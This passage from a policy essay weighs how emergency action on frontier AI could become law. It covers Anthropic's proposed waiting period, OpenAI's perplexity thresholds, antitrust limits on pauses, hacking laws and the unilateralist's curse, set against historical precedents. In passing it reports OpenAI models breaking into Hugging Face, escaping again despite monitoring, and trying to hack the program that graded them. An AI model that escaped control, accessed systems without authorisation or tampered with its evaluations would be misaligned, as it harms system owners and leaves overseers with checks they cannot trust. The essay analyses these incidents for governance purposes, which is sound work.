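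Competition probably explains most of the gap between the two numbers. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could fall behind. A statute would delay its American rivals equally, but not Chinese developers, whom he puts six to twelve months behind. If each wait delayed the next American model by its full length, and Chinese companies kept their pace, the American lead would be gone after two to six generations. He therefore pairs the speed limit with tighter export controls on China, and his proposal is much weaker if those controls fail.

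The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the details. thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not game if they chose to, and wants Anthropic to explain how the tests and audits would be enforced. Anthropic now decides for itself what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. Under the proposal, that distinction would become a legal one, and a developer would gain months of work by getting a project classified favorably.

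### OpenAI's proposals

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on September 9. Lehane argued that AI's growing role in building AI "demands more than voluntary commitments", and that the rules should cover the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable systems. One of his proposals follows from the summer's break-ins. If a model gets past another organisation's security during development or testing and reaches its protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing.

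The two companies differ on preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. Amodei wants a federal statute to be a floor, so that states can go further in most areas, and he opposes any protection from lawsuits for companies that comply with it. Lehane supports state laws "until Congress acts" and hopes that Congress will then codify what the states have in common, which he calls reverse federalism. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's fuller blueprint from earlier in the year and found that it specified preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend. If Congress enacted such a plan in that order, it would override state laws first, and the federal safeguards might arrive years later.

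A second proposal came on November 30, within hours of Amodei's. In OpenAI's post *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as safety methods improve. They also propose a series of capability thresholds, each of which a developer could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The test for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. NDTV Profit reported that Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

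### Measuring capability by perplexity

To measure models against a threshold, OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other tests. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero.

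Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores in its *Perplexity and Intelligence*. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, each score converts into a typical probability for the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
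| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kind |

He proposes that developers agree not to cross some value of the measure until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The measure is appealing because it stays informative after models become too capable for ordinary tests. It also has an advantage over the computing thresholds in SB 53 and the EU Act, which don't account for better methods that let developers build a stronger model with the same amount of computing.

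Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The scores he published come from predicting OpenAI's internal code, which rivals do not have. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, small gains may bring large jumps in ability. The score also cannot be used to predict which abilities will appear.

His most damaging concession is that perplexity doesn't measure anything a model gains after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though the models are nearly three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason through long problems, a gain that a limit based on perplexity alone would hardly have captured. A company that reached such a limit could stop pretraining and keep improving its model by reinforcement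 learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August and September. Perplexity might serve as one of several triggers in a statute, but it would be a poor choice as the only one.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief does not consider the companies' scores directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

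### May rivals agree to slow down?

A shared limit would be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic's delay raises no such problem because the company decided on it alone, and a rival could also lawfully copy it independently. But a court may infer an agreement from circumstances. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September essay within hours. Endorsing an essay is lawful, but if all of them had then delayed models by the same six weeks, lawyers would have asked whether they had agreed to do so.

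Good motives may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. There is also reason to be suspicious when companies cooperate on safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American car makers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the car makers settled.

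Courts usually treat technical standards more leniently than price-fixing and weigh their benefits. A limit that a company may exceed once it can monitor its model looks more like a product standard than a cartel's quota. But courts mostly weigh benefits to competition, and it is hard to predict how a judge would weigh the risk of losing control of AI.

The Accord does not settle whether developers can agree to wait without breaking antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune just because officials had known of their price-fixing scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers could ask the Justice Department to say in advance whether it would sue, although its answer would not stop private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act offers a defence to companies that follow a voluntary agreement made under government supervision. Developers may also lobby Congress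 together without breaking antitrust law. A statute that made every developer wait would solve the problem, since no company would need its rivals' agreement.

### Objections from both directions

Some critics think such a law would serve the companies asking for it. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that rules only the richest laboratories can afford to follow would let them "close the club behind them", in the words of Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei and Lehane would exempt small developers. That protects a start-up today but not one about to reach the frontier, when an incumbent would most want it stopped. Johnson & Johnson had a similar interest in the 1982 packaging rule, which was still a good rule. But a seal cost every drug maker a little, whereas a 90-day wait would most hurt a challenger that is catching up quickly.

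Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. This is unfair to the June essay, which proposed limiting the government's power to four risks and asked for safeguards against abuse. The objection still has force after the Fable letter, but officials imposed that suspension without any AI statute, so rejecting a new law would not take the power away from them. A statute with defined grounds and a right of appeal might restrain them more than export law does.

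Others object that both companies ask for too little. Häggström wants the race stopped rather than slowed, and compares it to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, its benefits are large, and he believes it can be built safely. thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Without an answer, it is hard to tell how much of his opposition depends on China.

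Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. Yet the Trump administration has itself intervened in the industry. It forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, asked OpenAI to restrict one of its own, and sponsored the Accord. It seems to object less to intervening than to a standing rule that would bind the companies, and perhaps the government, in advance.

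Congress had passed no frontier safety law by the end of November 2026. Lehane wrote in September that several serious proposals were taking shape in Congress and urged members to act before they adjourned. At the end of November, Amodei was still offering an "early outline" of a bill. He also backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, but they concern export controls and would not make American developers wait for anything. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins on January 3, 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced.

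## What the cases share and how far they fit AI developers

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by the end of November 2026, four months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. That delay is not long compared with earlier cases. Congress took 22 months to legislate on Lincoln's order, and the treaty that followed the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* took effect after eight years.

| Actor | Legal basis at the time | Route | Time to a binding rule | Who received the authority | Limits attached | Later reversal |
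|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln, 1861 | Disputed reading of the Constitution | Statute | 22 months | The president | Lists of prisoners; release of those not indicted | Power ended with the war |
| New York bankers, 1907 | Doubtful, but officials tolerated it | Statute | 7 months; 6 years for the Federal Reserve | Bankers' associations, then the Federal Reserve | Cap, tax and expiry date on the 1908 currency | Congress narrowed emergency lending in 2010 |
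| Britain, 1967 | None claimed | Treaty | 8 years to take effect | Coastal states | Grave and imminent danger; proportionate measures; arbitration | None |
| Canada, 1970 | Its own statute, which the US rejected | Treaty | 12 years to an agreed text | States with ice-covered waters | No discrimination; due regard to navigation | None |
| Molecular biologists, 1974 | None needed | Funding condition | 23 months | NIH | Funded institutions only | NIH relaxed the rules from 1978 |
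| Johnson & Johnson, 1982 | Control of its own product | Regulation | 5 weeks | FDA | Listed products; choice of design | None; the FDA later tightened the rule |
| Security Council, laws for all states, 2001 | Disputed reading of the UN Charter | Repeated resolutions | At once | The Council | Very few | None |
| Security Council, blacklist, 2001 | Disputed reading of the UN Charter | Resolutions | At once | A committee of the Council | None at first | Ombudsperson from 2009 |
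| WHO, 2003 | Contestable implied power | Regulations with an opt-out | 4 years to take effect | The director-general | Expert committee; recommendations lapse after three months | More openness after 2010 |
| Domain registries, 2009 | Breach of contract, which ICANN waived | Contract procedure | 8 months | ICANN | Specific contract terms, for as long as necessary | None |
| French government, 2015 | A 1955 statute | Statute | 2 years | Interior minister and prefects | Terrorism only; a judge approves searches; expiry date | None; Parliament removed the expiry date |
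| Facebook, 2021 | Contract with users | Company protocol | No binding rule | Facebook | One month to two years, extendable | Meta withdrew it in 2024 |
| US Commerce Department, 2026 | Stretched export law | Bills pending | None yet | Undecided | Undecided | Department lifted the controls after 18 days |
| OpenAI, 2026 | None needed | Company protocol | None yet | OpenAI | Chosen by OpenAI | Training resumed |

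How quickly an emergency action became a rule depended more on whether somebody already had power over the people involved than on the scale of the harm. Seven deaths led to a packaging rule in five weeks because the FDA already regulated drug packages. ICANN needed only eight months because the registries were under contract to it. Most new statutes and grant conditions took about two years, and agreements between governments took longest. The emergency currency of 1908 came sooner than most statutes, perhaps because Congress made it temporary and copied a method that banks already used.

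Bankers, biologists and drug makers all ended up under a public authority, although each group helped write its own rules. Governments and international bodies mostly kept the powers they had taken and accepted some limits on them. Facebook also kept its power, but the resulting protocol was the easiest of the rules to withdraw. Complete reversal was otherwise rare, and opponents usually won better procedures without removing the power itself.

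### Why some actions became rules

People remember most of these episodes because they left rules behind, so the cases cannot show how often an emergency action leads to a rule. A fair estimate would require listing actions, such as every drug recall in a decade, and counting how many produced a regulation. The same bias weakens any explanation of why actions get codified. If nine out of ten codified actions had a ready model to copy, but so did nine out of ten forgotten actions, having a model would explain little. The failed DNA bills of 1977 and the AI bills that have not passed are the nearest thing here to a comparison group.

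A widely accepted threat helps explain timing. The Security Council began legislating for the world 17 days after the September 11 attacks, when hardly any government would have objected. But Canada acted before any oil had spilled in the Arctic, and Berg's committee described its concern as a potential risk. Public worry alone is not enough. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined two issues, so some of those voters may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than catastrophe. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reported that President Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

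Visible success explains less about which emergency actions become rules. It helped WHO after SARS and probably helped ICANN, but the bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* left oil on the beaches and the treaty came anyway. Failure can also lead to a rule, usually by transferring the power to somebody else. The New York Clearing House lost its role partly because it had not protected the trust companies. OpenAI's second escape in September 2026, after the company had installed new monitoring, similarly gives legislators an argument for outside control.

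California offers a rough test of whether having a legal template ready is decisive. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. His executive order of September 2026 revived parts of the bill amid alarm over the summer's incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The bill's text had been available for two years, so it cannot explain why he changed his mind, but it helps explain what he proposed. His political position may have changed too, since many people expect him to run for president. Legal templates also spread between governments and companies. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) finds language from California's laws in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress.

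A new power can also look ordinary if it follows a familiar model. Heupel and colleagues describe how the committee overseeing Resolution 1540 asked governments for implementation reports much like those they already sent to UN human rights bodies. The Council did not punish governments that failed to comply, and it involved outside organisations and academics in the work, so potential critics had less reason to object. Amodei's comparisons with aircraft certification and bank supervision may reassure legislators in the same way, whether or not AI resembles aircraft or banks.

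Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The Tylenol case suggests that companies ask for rules they can afford. Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it was likely to soon cause a disaster that did more than $1 billion in damage or left more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced last summer. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

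Powerful actors do not always get their way, as the dispute over the Security Council's blacklist showed. The new Congress will be another test of how much their interests matter. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may advance it without its Republican co-author. If a law passes in 2027 while the evidence of danger and the available drafts stay much the same, the most likely reason will be the change of control in Congress. But neither majority reaches the two thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

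The four explanations seem to answer different questions. A threat creates the opportunity to legislate, and an existing text shapes much of what legislators enact. Interests affect who holds the power and how tightly the law limits it. Success matters most later, when people decide whether to keep the power. With so few cases, this is only a reasonable guess.

### Self-restraint, customers and other people's systems

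A developer's self-restraint can become a legal duty fairly easily, because the company has already shown it can do what the law would require. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations from a panel of experts that would make such restraint mandatory in California. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state could cap the use of AI to build better AI. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating AI development. Without those figures, officials could hardly tell whether a company was obeying a cap.

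Limits on customers can become contract terms or licence conditions. A company that offers its model's full hacking abilities only to vetted security firms can require identity checks in the contract and reserve the right to cut off access. A regulator could make those terms a condition of offering the model, and require cloud companies that resell it to impose the same terms on their customers. This would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer could not cut off access.

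Acting on other people's systems is much harder to legalise. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to send code that intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. It also lets some victims sue. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies, but not well-meaning companies. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, it is a crime to try to gain access knowing that it is unauthorised, even if no damage results.

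Suppose Anthropic found a stolen copy of one of its models running on a university's hijacked server. It could ask the university to delete the copy, seek a court order as Microsoft did against botnets, or go to the FBI, which could apply for a warrant. Anthropic could not lawfully break in and delete the files itself, even if it were certain of the danger. A 2017 bill would have let victims of hacking enter an attacker's computer to disrupt an attack or destroy stolen files, but Congress never passed it.

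In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Officials had similarly chosen not to prosecute the clearing houses for issuing emergency money. Neither decision created a right to act or prevented private lawsuits. A developer that needed to intervene regularly would need a statute that let a public authority approve each operation and set its limits.

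Laws on unauthorised access also depend heavily on a person's intent, which makes them hard to apply when an AI agent breaks into a system without anyone telling it to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The case may show how far existing law makes developers liable for such attacks.

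### The unilateralist's curse

Even if the law let developers intervene in other people's systems, there would be a reason not to let each of them decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want the common good, but they judge the action separately and sometimes make mistakes. If the action is harmful, one member who overestimates its value is enough to cause the harm. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, decided that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

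In the model, each agent's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. If *N* agents make independent errors, and each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging a harmful action worthwhile, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

In a hypothetical case, five developers can each delete an apparently dangerous program from strangers' computers. Deletion would do more harm than good, but each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it justified. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. Over ten such situations, the chance of at least one mistaken deletion is about 92 per cent. This can happen even if no developer is reckless or selfish, because the one most optimistic about intervening decides for everyone.

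A pause has the opposite problem, because one developer can spoil it by continuing. If each of the five has a 90 per cent chance of honouring the pause, the chance that all of them do is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling as the same curse in reverse, provided that the spoiler honestly misjudges what is best. The arithmetic is the same for a developer that breaks the pause to win customers, but the motive is different. Sharing evidence might persuade a developer that is honestly mistaken, whereas a selfish one would need a penalty.

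Both calculations assume that developers make their choices independently. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their mistakes will partly coincide. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrong intervention would fall from 23 to 5 per cent, but any wrong intervention would involve all five developers. During a pause, developers also react to one another, so once one resumes training, the others may no longer be 90 per cent likely to hold back.

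A shared rule could require three of the five developers to agree before anyone intervened, instead of letting each decide alone. If their errors were still independent, the chance of a mistaken intervention would be about 0.1 per cent. But the rule would also block some justified interventions. If each developer recognised a justified intervention 80 per cent of the time, a majority would agree about 94 per cent of the time, whereas at least one developer would almost certainly act if each could decide alone. For a pause, enforcement matters more than voting. Penalties that raised each developer's chance of complying from 90 to 99 per cent would raise the chance that all five complied from 59 to 95 per cent.

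Without a rule, developers could compare evidence or each require a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one version of Bostrom and colleagues' model, where the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1, each of two agents should act only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate exceeds 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* similarly argues that the problem affects only agents who ignore their own fallibility. That is right in theory, but each developer would have to know roughly how many others faced the same choice and trust them to be equally cautious.

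*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a stronger objection: Bostrom and colleagues themselves concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. WHO's SARS alert, for example, was assertive and probably saved lives. People may remember lone actors who were right more readily than those who were wrong. Even so, the objection has real force for warnings and self-restraint, which others can ignore or undo, but much less for deleting files from a stranger's computer.

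### What a codified power needs

The earlier cases suggest five requirements for turning an emergency action into a standing power:

- **A trigger.** The 1969 convention requires a grave and imminent danger, whereas Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely without any published standard.
- **A named decision-maker.** Lincoln and Taney disagreed about who could suspend habeas corpus, and Congress never settled the question.
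- **A time limit.** WHO's recommendations lapse after three months unless the director-general renews them. France's experience suggests that renewals need a limit too.
- **Outside review.** Kadi could not challenge the Security Council's blacklist directly, and had to attack the European law that applied it.
- **A remedy for error.** A coastal state must pay for damage caused by excessive measures, but the civilians whom Lincoln's army had held lost their claims and received nothing.

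Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days does best on the time limit, and it would not require prior proof that a model was dangerous. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead make a model's release conditional on federal testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That approach could stop a dangerous model for longer, but it requires a reliable test. Amodei's plan combines the two approaches by letting an agency extend the wait.

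Its trigger is weaker because a developer could make five small improvements instead of one large one and claim that no single model was significantly more capable. To prevent this, a law could require each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a full wait.

The agency's ability to extend the wait is the part most like an emergency power. Extensions would need a maximum length, and the agency would need to give reasons for them. Otherwise, a temporary delay could become a ban without a vote in Congress. The length of the initial wait would also be open to bargaining. In May 2026, a leaked draft executive order would have given the government access to new models 90 days before release, while some companies wanted 14 days, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*.

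Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had observed the wait, but only if they were free to displease the company. Rif Saurous of METR told California's senate in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Newsom's panel suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies hire their own. Courts offer a second check, but Heupel and colleagues note that judges often refuse to restrain governments during an emergency, because they fear obstructing the response or lack the necessary information.

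A remedy for error has to cover both needless delays and mistaken approvals. A developer that waited needlessly would lose up to three months that it could not get back, so it would need a quick appeal. If officials wrongly let a model through, it might already have helped design its successor by the time they noticed, so the agency would also need the power to stop work on the successor.

California's panel proposed the more drastic power to order a model shut down. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger had passed, and investigate afterwards.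 The proposal meets most of the requirements, but an open-ended order needs a fixed review date, as France's long emergency showed.

Anthropic's draft would reverse the order of events by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could stop a model. No other agency could suspend one. This would protect developers better but take longer, and it would partly roll back the freedom of action the government had in June 2026. According to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu cited the same episode in support of his AI Kill Switch Act, complaining that Commerce had resorted awkwardly to an export law. The improvised suspension of Fable has thus become an argument both for writing the power into law and for limiting it.

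California may legislate first. In November, Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers could adopt the panel's text in a month, but they would have little time to decide how long a shutdown may last or what happens if officials are wrong.

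### How AI development differs

Anyone can see a stranded tanker, but outsiders usually cannot see that a company has started a training run. NIH had a similar difficulty with laboratories and relied heavily on them to report their own violations. AI developers have more reason to stay silent, because details of a training method are commercially valuable and details of a security flaw may help attackers. A duty to pause is still possible despite this secrecy, but it would require inspection.

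The speed of AI is easier to accommodate. An AI agent can do damage within minutes, and a developer may release several new models in the two years a legislature often needs to write a statute. Legislators can authorise emergency decisions in advance and let an agency set and revise technical thresholds, much as NIH revised its containment levels.

Foreign rivals limit how long a national pause can last, because legislators would come under pressure to end it as the American lead over China narrowed. Adding a sixth independent developer to the earlier calculation, even one as reliable as the others, would lower the chance that all of them honoured a pause, from 59 to 53 per cent. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed a secure line to China for serious AI incidents, modelled on the Soviet-era red phone, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The line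 could help both governments respond to an accident, but it would not make either country's developers pause.

The most serious difference may be in measurement, because every trigger depends on it. Biologists could test whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* survived outside the laboratory, and the bacteria could not interfere with the test. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, however, tried to hack the program grading them. A model that can interfere with its own test may look safer than it is, so officials would need evidence from several sources before relying on a threshold.

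The worst harms that people fear from AI have also not occurred. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by leading laboratories has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A binding rule is still possible, since the Canadian law and the DNA guidelines were both adopted without waiting for the disasters they were meant to prevent. But the biologists depended on NIH for money, and Canada could legislate for the waters it claimed. Private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI, so no single funder could impose a pause as a condition of its grants. Legislators would have to act before the harm occurred, which Congress declined to do for recombinant DNA.
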